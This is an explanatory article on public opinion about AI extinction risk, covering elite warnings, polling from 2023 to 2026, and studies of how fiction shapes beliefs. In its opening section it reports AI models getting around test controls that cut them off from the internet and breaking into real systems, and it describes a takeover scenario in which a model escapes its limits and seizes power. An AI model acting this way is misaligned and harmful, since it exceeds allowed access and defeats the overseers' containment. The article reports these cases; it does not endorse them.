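# Public perception of AI existential risk and of elite-led responses to it

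## What existential risk from AI is, and who speaks and acts on it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as people surviving but losing any say over their own future. Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems, or people using them, cause one of those outcomes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", a phrase taken from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Mass unemployment or a disaster that kills millions falls outside the definition if humanity could recover from it.

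One route to such an outcome is loss of control. Developers cannot yet reliably make an AI model's behaviour and apparent objectives match what people want, a difficulty researchers call the alignment problem. Hall describes the feared sequence in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, a September 2026 report for Scientific American, in which a model gets around the limits on it, alters its own inner workings to gain power, and becomes too capable for anyone to control. Researchers call an AI system far more capable than people a superintelligence.

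The other route is catastrophic misuse, in which a person or government deliberately uses AI to do enormous harm. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) lists the misuse risks of cyberattacks and bioterrorism alongside loss of control. Most misuse would fall far short of an existential catastrophe, but an engineered pandemic might not.

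Some AI models have already got out of their test environments. Hall reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test got around the controls that cut them off from the internet and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Anthropic disclosed three cases that month in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that had mistakenly stayed connected to the internet, and a fourth in September. The company at first attributed the cases mainly to operational failures, but later said that the models' biased reasoning and recklessness had played a part. It is much less clear what these incidents imply about extinction. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that the incidents so far had "generally been security incidents", and that better security practice may be the more attainable place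 to start, though he admitted that alignment looks much harder than ordinary security work.

### Three kinds of elite-led response

"Elite" can mean having wealth, formal power or expert standing, and people often have one without the others. The head of an AI company has formal power and usually wealth, while a 27-year-old researcher there has expert standing but not much formal power. Elites who act on a risk may protect themselves privately, warn the public, or do safety work inside companies or with donors' money.

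Evidence that people are privately protecting themselves against AI risk is thin. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told the BBC that colleagues were quietly making contingency plans and that some had looked at rural property. That detail comes second-hand from a blog essay, SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), and concerns unnamed people. Looking at rural property is also a much smaller step than building the bunkers that journalists have attributed to technology billionaires.

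Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 is a clear example of a public warning by someone in a senior position. Amodei argued that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

The same essay also included company-run safety work. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026), a commentator's newsletter, reported that Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading companies with the same access as employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so at once. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, promised the same within hours. Companies can drop voluntary commitments like these whenever they want. The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) noted that Anthropic had removed from its charter a pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks. Wealthy donors pay for research at nonprofits or universities, which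 gives them no direct control over what the companies build.

### The public warnings, 2023 to 2026

People who run AI companies were warning about extinction before they had major products to sell. In a blog post in February 2015, months before co-founding OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Large-scale organised public warnings came later, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had made the technology familiar.

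On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act quickly. Its concerns included propaganda, the automation of jobs and nonhuman minds that might one day replace humanity. It also said that decisions about these risks "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". The letter was therefore in part a protest against elite control of AI, although some of its best-known signatories, including Elon Musk, belonged to the elite themselves.

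More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no company paused. A year later, Aguirre (2024) wrote for the institute in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up. Aguirre could point to a good deal of government activity in that year, including an executive order by President Biden, a British summit on AI safety and the European Union's AI Act. The timing does not establish that the letter caused any of it.

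The second warning, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, came ten weeks after the first. In a single sentence, its signatories declared that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They did not say how AI might cause extinction or call for a pause or a law. The center, a nonprofit, kept the statement short to make it easier for experts to voice this concern and to show publicly how many of them shared it.

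The statement commits its signatories to little, so people who agree on little else could sign it. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also signed, as did Bill Gates, the congressman Ted Lieu and the climate writer Bill McKibben. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that leaders from Meta had not signed when the center announced the statement on 30 May. Pollsters have since asked samples of the public about the statement's exact wording, which is one reason it appears so often in research on opinion.

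In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow modern AI systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, that a superintelligence made this way would end up with aims nobody chose, and that it would have no reason to keep humans alive while pursuing them. They want development halted worldwide. That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which had earlier called for a six-month pause, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. More than 134,000 people have signed the call.

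By the summer of 2026, many of the people asking for restraint worked for AI companies. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, though the statement did not commit their employers to anything.

Coxon's resignation on 8 September was much blunter. Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives", and that executives who spoke carefully to the press expressed fear in private. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Fortune. According to Stanciuc's summary in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling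 with our lives* (2026), Coxon argued that the companies' safety work is inadequate for the pressure it is under, and that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Coxon did not call the safety work fake.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had not resigned, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) and Hall both reported the estimate. Stanciuc points out that it is a personal judgment. There are no past cases from which to calculate such a number, and another well-informed researcher could give a very different one. A few days later, Coxon told the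 BBC that staff still at the companies were "genuinely frightened", as reported in The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026).

### From a warning to an opinion

Several steps separate a warning from any change in policy. A person encounters a story, such as a film, a news report or a resignation post, and interprets it. They may then change their view of the risk and, separately, of whoever is telling the story. Next, they may support or oppose some measure, and some people also act by writing to a representative, donating or marching. The sequence can stop at any point, and a change at one step does not determine what happens at the next.

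Politicians disagreed sharply about the September warnings. Senator Bernie Sanders believed the insiders and, as Fortune reported, promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. President Trump rejected both the risk and the people describing it, and according to Grech called the premise a "sick conspiracy".

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is the most instructive of the three. Karpf, a longtime critic of manifestos by technology executives, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and concluded that the industry should not be trusted to police itself. A reader who reasons this way accepts part of the message, trusts the messenger less, and favours tougher measures than the messenger proposed. A pollster who asked only "are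 you worried about AI?" would miss most of that. Fortune also reports a suspicion among skeptics that talk of extinction serves to make the companies' products seem all-powerful. A warning could leave someone who holds that view less worried about AI and more hostile to the people who build it.

It is hard to tell whether a story caused any of these changes, because people who choose to see a film or attend an event may have differed from everyone else beforehand. This problem is called self-selection. Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 adults whether AI could end humanity. Of the 200 who have seen a film about a murderous AI, 120 (60%) say yes, compared with 320 (40%) of the 800 who have not. The film may have raised worry by 20 percentage points, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to see it. Statisticians can adjust for age, education and whatever else the pollster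 recorded, but not for differences that nobody measured.

Now suppose a researcher recruits 1,000 adults who have not seen the film and tosses a coin for each to decide whether they watch it or an unrelated film of the same length. The coin toss doesn't depend on what anyone already believes, so the two groups differ at the start only by chance, and statisticians can estimate how large those differences are likely to be. If 46% of the people who watched the film then say yes, compared with 44% of the others, the two-point gap is well within what chance produces in groups of about 500. The researcher would have good reason to think that self-selection accounted for most of the original 20-point gap. If the results were instead 60% and 40%, the film would be the only plausible cause.

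A survey experiment is a cheaper way to apply the same logic. Researchers randomly assign respondents to read different texts or answer different questions, then compare the answers. The method has its own weakness: respondents read the text because a researcher gave it to them, and they usually answer minutes later. Those conditions differ from those of someone who came across Coxon's posts on a phone, with a thousand replies underneath.

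The Harvard audience shows how large self-selection can be. Before the talk, the median answer among the 89 people whom Kestin and Soares could track through the evening was already in the 40–60% range for the probability of an existential catastrophe. AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 had given a median of 5%. The questions differed in that the Harvard version told people to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and AI had advanced a great deal between the two surveys. Even so, anyone who polled the audience only after the talk and compared it with those researchers would have attributed to the speaker a gap that mostly existed beforehand.

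## What the public believes about AI and human extinction

Most Americans now tell pollsters they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Far fewer say extinction is likely, and in June 2026 almost none of the voters who called it likely put AI among their top two issues. The evidence comes mainly from polls of the general public, which avoid much of the self-selection in the Harvard audience. Pollsters recruit people who roughly resemble the adult population, then weight the answers to correct for over- or underrepresented groups. On their own, such polls cannot show why people hold these views.

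### The polls of autumn 2026

Politico published a poll eight days after Coxon resigned. The research company Public First had questioned 2,064 US adults online between 13 and 15 September about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that 17% answered "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% moderate, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. The margin of error was plus or minus 2.2 percentage points, which accounts for chance in who answered but not for any effect of the wording.

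Quinnipiac University got a higher figure by asking adults nationally how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned (38% very and 35% somewhat), 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all.

Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing the harm. More people chose humans (52%) than agents (33%). Those who chose humans may still be worried about existential risk, because deliberate misuse is one route to extinction, and they may be nearly as worried about agents. Still, campaigners who talk only about machines escaping control are describing the danger that fewer people put first.

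Three other autumn polls measured broader concerns about AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people, though such harm could range from financial loss to extinction. Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 adults over the four days to 20 September and found that 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% a positive one (Reuters, *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high*, 2026). The Associated Press and the polling centre NORC found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% at about the right pace and 8% too slowly. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported on 8 October that about 8 in 10 also called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

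None of those figures measures belief in extinction. People can want AI to slow down for more ordinary reasons. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the AP interviewed, for example, put job losses first, including the loss of his own.

### Why the figures differ

A few months earlier, a poll that asked a different question found a much lower figure. The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

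Some of the gap between 27% and Quinnipiac's 73% may reflect a real change in opinion, since the September warnings came between the two polls. Some may also arise because one poll surveyed registered voters and the other surveyed all adults. But most of it probably comes from differences between the questions. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of AI killing everyone can truthfully say both that they are very concerned and that extinction is unlikely. Quinnipiac's wording made agreement easier still, because people can believe something "could potentially" threaten survival without thinking it probable.

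Questions about concern also mix how likely people think extinction is with how bad they think it would be. People who answer "not concerned" may think AI could never cause extinction, that it is centuries away, or that there is no point worrying about something they can't affect. A pollster who offers only four levels of concern cannot tell these people apart.

People attach different numbers to the same verbal label for likelihood. A moderate risk of rain might mean 40%, while a moderate risk of an aeroplane crashing presumably means far below 1%. The 26% of Politico's respondents who saw a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity could include people using both scales.

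Asking for a percentage removes that ambiguity, but many people have never thought about the probability of human extinction, and some write 50% to mean they have no idea. A few very high answers can also raise the average a lot. Researchers therefore often report the median, the middle answer when all the answers are ordered from lowest to highest.

Pollsters can instead ask people to choose among threats. The answers show which threats people put ahead of others, but not how large they think each one is.

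Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has used both of these methods, though its figures are now dated. In a 2023 survey, about 17% of respondents picked AI as a likely cause of human extinction, while 55% picked nuclear war. An earlier Rethink survey asked for a probability instead, and the median answer for AI was near 15%. The 17% and the 15% do not confirm each other, because the first is the share of respondents who picked AI and the second is a probability that about half the respondents matched or exceeded in their answers.

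For example, suppose 100 people all believe that AI has a 15% chance of causing extinction and nuclear war a 20% chance. If a pollster asks them for the single most likely cause, or whether AI is more likely than not to cause extinction, nobody picks AI or says yes. If the pollster asks whether they are concerned, perhaps 90 say yes, because a 15% chance of everyone dying is alarming. A newspaper could report that either 0% or 90% of the public fears extinction from AI, depending on which question was asked.

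Real data show a similar pattern. Among Americans who used AI tools at least somewhat often in 2023, 63% told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, and 70% were as concerned about nuclear weapons. They could express concern about both threats. When Rethink's respondents picked likely causes of extinction, more than three times as many picked nuclear war as AI. The samples differed, so the question format may not explain the whole contrast, but it must explain much of it.

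Nuclear war has stayed at the top of lists of likely causes of human extinction. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,128 adult citizens on 14–16 August 2025, respondents could choose up to three likely causes. Nuclear war got 55%, climate change 34% and a pandemic 26%. Because of the three-choice limit, these results would not count anyone who feared AI but ranked it fourth.

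### How concern has changed since 2023

Since 2023, YouGov has tracked public concern by repeatedly asking people how concerned they are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". In 2023, 19% of 20,810 US adults were very concerned and 27% were somewhat concerned. By 20 November that year, the figures were 18% and 25% among 1,989 adults (YouGov, 2023).

Concern then fell. MarketingProfs, a trade publication, reported that 36% of the 1,110 adults in YouGov's poll of late November and early December 2024 were very or somewhat concerned. Later in 2025 YouGov found that the share had risen again since March. The apparent trend therefore depends on the starting date, because concern declined for well over a year from 2023 before rising in 2025.

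People who know more about AI, or use it more, have tended to be more worried about extinction. In the late 2024 poll, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned. In 2023, 63% of frequent users of AI tools were concerned, compared with 37% of people who never used them. This is only an association. Learning about AI may alarm people, alarmed people may read more about it, or younger and better-educated people may be both more familiar with AI and more worried about it. Still, the association counts against the idea that the fear comes mostly from ignorance.

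American liberals are now more likely than conservatives to worry about AI ending humanity, though the two groups hardly differed in 2023. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

The timing of the divide is only weak evidence that the September warnings caused it, and part of the divide seems to be older. In March 2026, YouGov asked whether people were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, and 46% of Democrats were, compared with 37% of Republicans. These figures are by party rather than ideology, and the question was about technology rather than AI, so they cannot date the change exactly. They do suggest that some of the gap existed six months before Coxon resigned.

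Several explanations fit the figures. One is that people take cues from politicians they trust. Trump has dismissed the risk while Sanders has campaigned on it, so liberals and conservatives who follow politics have heard different accounts. Another is that liberals became less comfortable with a powerful technology once an administration they oppose was overseeing it. A third is economic. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), a Pew Research Center analysis, describes young adults' rising concern about AI and their worry about losing jobs to it. Young Americans lean liberal, and people who have come to dislike AI because of their job prospects may be more willing to agree with other negative claims about it, including that it could end humanity. Some people who were already worried about AI may also have started to call themselves liberals, which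 would change the makeup of the groups.

Concern among conservatives may have stayed flat because opposing influences cancelled out. Suppose that AI incidents and warnings raised concern by 9 points among both liberals and conservatives, and that loyalty to party leaders then raised liberals' concern by another 10 points and lowered conservatives' by 10. Liberals would have gone from 42% to 61% and conservatives from 45% to 44%, as YouGov recorded. The same figures would appear if liberals had reacted to events and conservatives had ignored them. Telling these explanations apart would take repeated interviews with the same people, or experiments that vary who delivers the warning.

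The size of the partisan divide also depends on the question. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, as did 60% of Trump voters, although Trump himself denies the danger. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll with The Economist on 18–21 September, reports a much wider gap, with 53% of Democrats calling the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans. The parties seem to disagree more about how serious the risk is than about whether it exists.

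Travis M., writing for the research site Clearer Thinking, found no statistically significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI. This conflicts with a political divide over extinction less than it seems to, because the study covered 16 different worries, and a divide over extinction could easily disappear in the total. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest, and people of any politics can worry about being scammed.

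### Opinion outside the United States

Most polls that mention extinction are American. International surveys more often cover AI's effects in general, and they show that American pessimism is not typical of the world.

Public First questioned more than 18,000 people in 15 countries for a survey reported in June 2026. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that the United States and Canada had the highest net share of people who expect AI to make society worse, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigeria was the most optimistic country, ahead of Vietnam, India and Brazil. GZERO Media links the optimism to hopes of economic growth and wider opportunity. Loss of human control was still among the most common fears across the survey, and many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control".

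YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in the week of the September warnings. Its finding does not establish that more Britons expect extinction, because worry about AI's impact covers jobs, schools and much else. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that concern about loss of control specifically has held steady at around 60% in various polls. They cite British government research from 2023 and a five-country survey by their own organisation, the Seismic Foundation.

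### How much the issue matters to people

People can agree that AI might end humanity without treating it as an important issue. An issue's salience is its rank among the problems people care about. Salience matters politically because legislators can safely ignore an opinion held by millions of people if it does not affect how any of them vote.

*On the Razor's Edge* (2025), a Seismic Foundation report, measured the salience of AI directly. In June 2025 the foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. People placed AI below unemployment, war, mental health, climate change and several other problems. The foundation is a nonprofit that wants to mobilise the public on AI, so it has an interest in the result, though low salience is not a flattering finding for a campaign group.

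Many of the same respondents worried about AI when asked about their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues report that 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships, while only 31% were confident that it would benefit humanity. They conclude that most people see AI as one of several pressures that make life less secure. If so, a person may be quite worried about AI and still name unemployment as the country's biggest problem.

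Trippenbach and colleagues found little sign that talk of extinction had changed this by 2025. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter and the one-sentence statement of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when news stories about suicides linked to chatbots made them rise. The researchers concede that search data are volatile and a poor guide to lasting commitment. Search data also miss people who are very frightened of something but don't google it.

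They then tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk ranked last of the six themes overall, but fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds. Like asking people to choose among causes of extinction, this method only ranks the options, so a message can come last and still persuade many people. The test also included only three messages about existential risk, a small sample of the ways to describe that risk.

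Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people rank their own possible extinction below unemployment because they avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms shape attitudes to AI. More simply, voters may think extinction is a long way off, or that no politician would do anything useful about it. Either belief would make it reasonable to vote on rents and wages instead.

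In The Argument's poll of June 2026, shortly before the September warnings, most voters who thought extinction likely did not treat AI as a top issue. Jain reports that 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but only 6% listed AI among their top two issues. Since 25% thought extinction likely and did not list AI, only about 2% both expected extinction and listed AI, or roughly one in 13 of those who expected it. Most of the 6% who listed AI must have had other reasons, probably including jobs.

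Some of the 27% of voters who said they expect AI to wipe out humanity probably do believe it and still care more about two other things. Others may have given a quick answer to a question they had never considered, in which case the 27% overstates how many people hold a settled belief. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until voters see its effects in their lives. Jain compares it with abortion: polls before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* did not show how badly the decision would hurt Republicans, and opinion moved sharply afterward. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing the poll with Jain, worried that it would take a crisis to make AI matter more to voters.

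It is still unclear whether September 2026 was enough of a crisis to change the public's priorities. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development, but general attitudes moved little. The share who said AI was having a negative impact rose from 36% in August to 39%, which could be chance, since the polls had a margin of error of 3 points. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little different from its March result.

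AP-NORC's finding that 8 in 10 people want the government to keep AI under human control doesn't settle the matter either. People rated each goal separately, so they could call all of them very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. A fair test would repeat The Argument's top-two question with a comparable sample of voters. Even a clear rise on that question would need careful interpretation, because a voter could move AI up the list over a data centre planned nearby. Ortutay and Sanders note that data centres had become prominent in major midterm races by October.

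## How fiction changes opinion, and what films about dangerous AI have been shown to do

*2001: A Space Odyssey* showed a computer killing astronauts in 1968, decades before YouGov asked anyone whether AI might end the human race. Experiments show that stories change what people believe, usually by a modest amount. But researchers who studied AI and robot fiction in particular found little sign that it makes the general public more afraid. Most of their evidence comes from surveys, which are a weak way to detect a film's effect.

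### Four routes from a story to a belief

Psychologists call absorption in a story narrative transportation. Transported viewers give their attention and feelings to the events on screen and hardly notice the room. Those events can leave impressions much as real experiences do, some of which may last. Researchers measure transportation with questionnaires, usually straight after the story. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues asked viewers to rate six statements, such as "The narrative affected me emotionally", from 1 to 7.

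People who already fear AI may find a film about it more absorbing. If everyone watches the same film and the most absorbed viewers end up the most afraid, their absorption may have increased their fear, or they may have been absorbed because they were already afraid. Assigning films at random doesn't solve this problem, because it determines which film people watch but not how absorbed they get.

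A story may also reduce counterarguing, the silent raising of objections to a message while taking it in. People tend to rebut an argument when they notice that someone is trying to persuade them, and someone following a chase scene is less likely to notice. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) reviews this theory and adds that people will sit through a thriller containing views they would never choose to hear in a lecture. To measure counterarguing, researchers typically ask people to write down the thoughts they had during the story and count the critical ones, or ask how hard they looked for flaws. Either request may prompt objections that people didn't have while watching.

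Films can also supply vivid examples of events that have never happened. People tend to judge an event more likely when they can easily think of an instance, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports that after New York's police acquired robotic dogs in 2020, residents recalled "Metalhead", an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which similar machines hunt people. City council members brought up the resemblance, and the contract ended in April 2021. Plenty of New Yorkers might have objected to police robots without the episode, though. Researchers can test for this effect by reminding a random half of their respondents about films before asking for their opinions.

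Cultivation is a much slower process, in which long exposure to what media, or one genre, usually show gradually shapes people's beliefs. The theory began in the 1970s with television as a whole, and later researchers applied it to single genres such as local news and science fiction. They ask people how often they watch the genre, then compare the beliefs of heavy and light viewers, adjusting for age, education and other factors. Researchers can't randomly assign people to watch science fiction for twenty years, so evidence for cultivation almost always has the self-selection problem.

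### How much a story changes people on average

Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, combined the results of many earlier studies. Across 37 studies with 7,376 participants, exposure to a story had a correlation of 0.17 with beliefs that matched the story. The correlations were 0.19 for attitudes, 0.17 for intentions and 0.23 for behaviour, though only five studies measured behaviour.

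A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, so 0.17 is small. If the two groups are the same size and their answers follow a bell curve, about 63 of 100 adults who got the story would hold a given belief more strongly than the middle person in a group of similar adults who did not. If the story had no effect, the number would be 50. Squaring the correlation shows that having had the story is associated with about 3% of the variation in how strongly people hold the belief.

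Rahmani and colleagues later pooled randomised experiments on films, television and radio dramas, comparing people who got the drama with people who got no message or an unrelated one. They report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out people's answers are. When both sets of results are converted to the same scale, they are close.

| Outcome | 2016 meta-analysis | 2025 meta-analysis |
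|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 63 in 100 | 62 in 100 |
| Attitudes | 65 in 100 | 61 in 100 |
| Intentions | 63 in 100 | 62 in 100 |
| Behaviour | 68 in 100 | 58 in 100 |

*People who got the story and scored above the middle person in the group that did not. No effect would be 50 in 100.*

The two estimates differ widely only on behaviour, where the higher one comes from five studies, so the lower one is probably closer to the truth. Health stories may have less effect. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, a meta-analysis of 25 studies, found an average correlation of only 0.063, which works out at 55 in 100. Audio and video stories had a significant effect, but printed ones did not.

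Several results from Rahmani and colleagues are relevant to films about AI. The effects were about as large after a delay as immediately after viewing. Dramas made as entertainment had about as much effect as dramas designed to persuade. But effects were larger in laboratories and online than in ordinary settings, which suggests that the averages overstate the effect of watching a film at home. Too few experiments measured salience to say much about whether stories change it. In 14 direct comparisons, stories did not significantly outperform factual messages with the same content. If that holds up, the main advantage of films over lectures is that they reach more people.

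These averages may not apply to views on extinction risk. At least half of the main experiments in the 2025 analysis were about health or prejudice, and drama did best at reducing prejudice. Science fiction may also be less persuasive than realistic drama. Appel and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people used information from a fantastic story to answer questions about the real world, but less than when the same information came from an everyday story.

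Even a film with the average effect would barely move a national poll unless a great many people saw it. If one adult in ten did, the share of those viewers who held the belief more strongly than the median person had before the film would rise by 13 percentage points. That is 1.3 percentage points across all adults, less than the margin of error in Politico's poll.

### *The Day After* and nuclear war

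About 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the American Midwest, when ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983. Overpeck (2012), in *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’*, describes how campaigners for a freeze on the build-up of nuclear weapons organised viewing parties because they expected the film to win people over. Conservatives feared it would. William Rusher, publisher of the magazine *National Review*, predicted "an ignorant public hysteria". Members of an antinuclear doctors' group cleared their schedules for the next day to help distraught viewers, but the hotlines received few calls.

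Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, surveyed random samples of Americans by telephone on the evening *The Day After* was broadcast, both before and after it aired. The film did not transform views on armaments or nuclear war. The researchers also examined messages to the White House, Congress, ABC and antinuclear groups, and found no new mass movement. The one surprise was that the film helped President Reagan, though its opponents had thought it would undermine his arms policy. The effect may have been small partly because campaigners had already won over much of the public. Overpeck notes that as many as 8 in 10 people supported a nuclear freeze in polls by 1982.

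Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, asked different questions and found very different effects. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, nuclear war was more salient to people, and they rated their chances of surviving one lower, wanted less to survive it, and had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent it. Yet they were more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activity, especially if they had watched the film.

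These findings are compatible, because people can think about nuclear war more often and with more dread without changing their opinion about missiles. It is also easy to tell an interviewer that you intend to act, and no new mass movement emerged, which suggests that many people did not follow through.

Many of the changes that Schofield and Pavelchak recorded appeared in the whole sample, including people who had not seen the film. They suggest that the publicity and argument around it contributed to the changes, which is plausible after weeks of coverage in every major newspaper. But a before-and-after survey cannot separate the film's effect from that of other news, and the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast. Surveying people on a single evening avoids that problem but misses any effect that takes more than a few hours to appear.

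Overpeck gives a good example of why the film's huge audience changed its views on policy so little. A television news programme interviewed two politically active families. The Levys supported nuclear deterrence and the Bartons supported a freeze. Both families thought the film argued against deterrence, but they judged that message by what they already believed. The Levys called the film propaganda, while the Bartons thought it would wake up the complacent.

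Much of the film's reputation comes from Reagan's reaction to it. He wrote in his memoirs that it "left me greatly depressed", and in 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles. Mental Floss, a popular magazine, mentions longstanding speculation that the film helped bring about this change. But the treaty came four years after the film, and Reagan's actions in the short term suggest otherwise. Overpeck reports that he continued to insist on placing new missiles in Europe and sped up research on missile defence. A film could change history by affecting one powerful person, but a single case with so many other influences can't show that this film did.

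According to Powell's thesis on nuclear anxiety, Americans' sense that nuclear war was imminent peaked in 1982 and was already declining when *The Day After* appeared, so the film did not start the fear of the period.

### What studies of AI and robot fiction found

Critics often accused campaigners against autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, of exploiting memories of films to scare the public by calling the weapons "killer robots". Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested this accusation by surveying a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They varied the wording and the order of the questions. Half the sample answered questions about the weapons first, and the other half started with questions about which science-fiction films and series they had seen.

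Neither change made a significant difference to the sample as a whole, they reported in Good Authority, a site where political scientists write about their research. Carpenter's first account of the wording test, on the blog Duck of Minerva, adds that nearly 40% of Americans strongly opposed the weapons and that any difference between the labels fell within the margin of error. With 500 people on each side of the comparison, the survey could easily have missed an effect of three or four points. It is good evidence that the label didn't create the opposition, but weaker evidence that the label had no effect.

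Young and Carpenter found that people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and that their opposition was stronger still if they had answered the questions about films first. This held only for the heaviest viewers. The link between viewing and opposition is just an association. The evidence that answering the film questions first increased opposition is a little stronger, because the researchers randomised the order of the questions. That result fits the idea that films affect people's opinions when people are thinking about them. However, findings that appear only in one small subgroup are often due to chance.

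In the spring of 2020, Nader and colleagues asked 1,222 people in the United States directly about a machine takeover, and 228 (19%) said that AI could take over the world. Respondents who got information about AI from entertainment were not significantly more or less likely to say this. Most respondents also got information elsewhere, so the survey did not compare people who knew about AI only from films with people who had no exposure to them.

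Finding the films realistic seemed to matter more. Among respondents who thought entertainment depicts AI realistically, 24% believed that AI could take over the world, compared with 19% of those who thought it does not. Nader and colleagues report a significant relationship, but a gap of that size between those two groups could easily be chance. The result may have been significant because the test also included the many people who had no view on realism, fewer of whom believed AI could take over. Even if the relationship is real, the direction of cause is unclear, because a convincing film may make a takeover seem possible, and a person who already thinks it possible will find the film more convincing.

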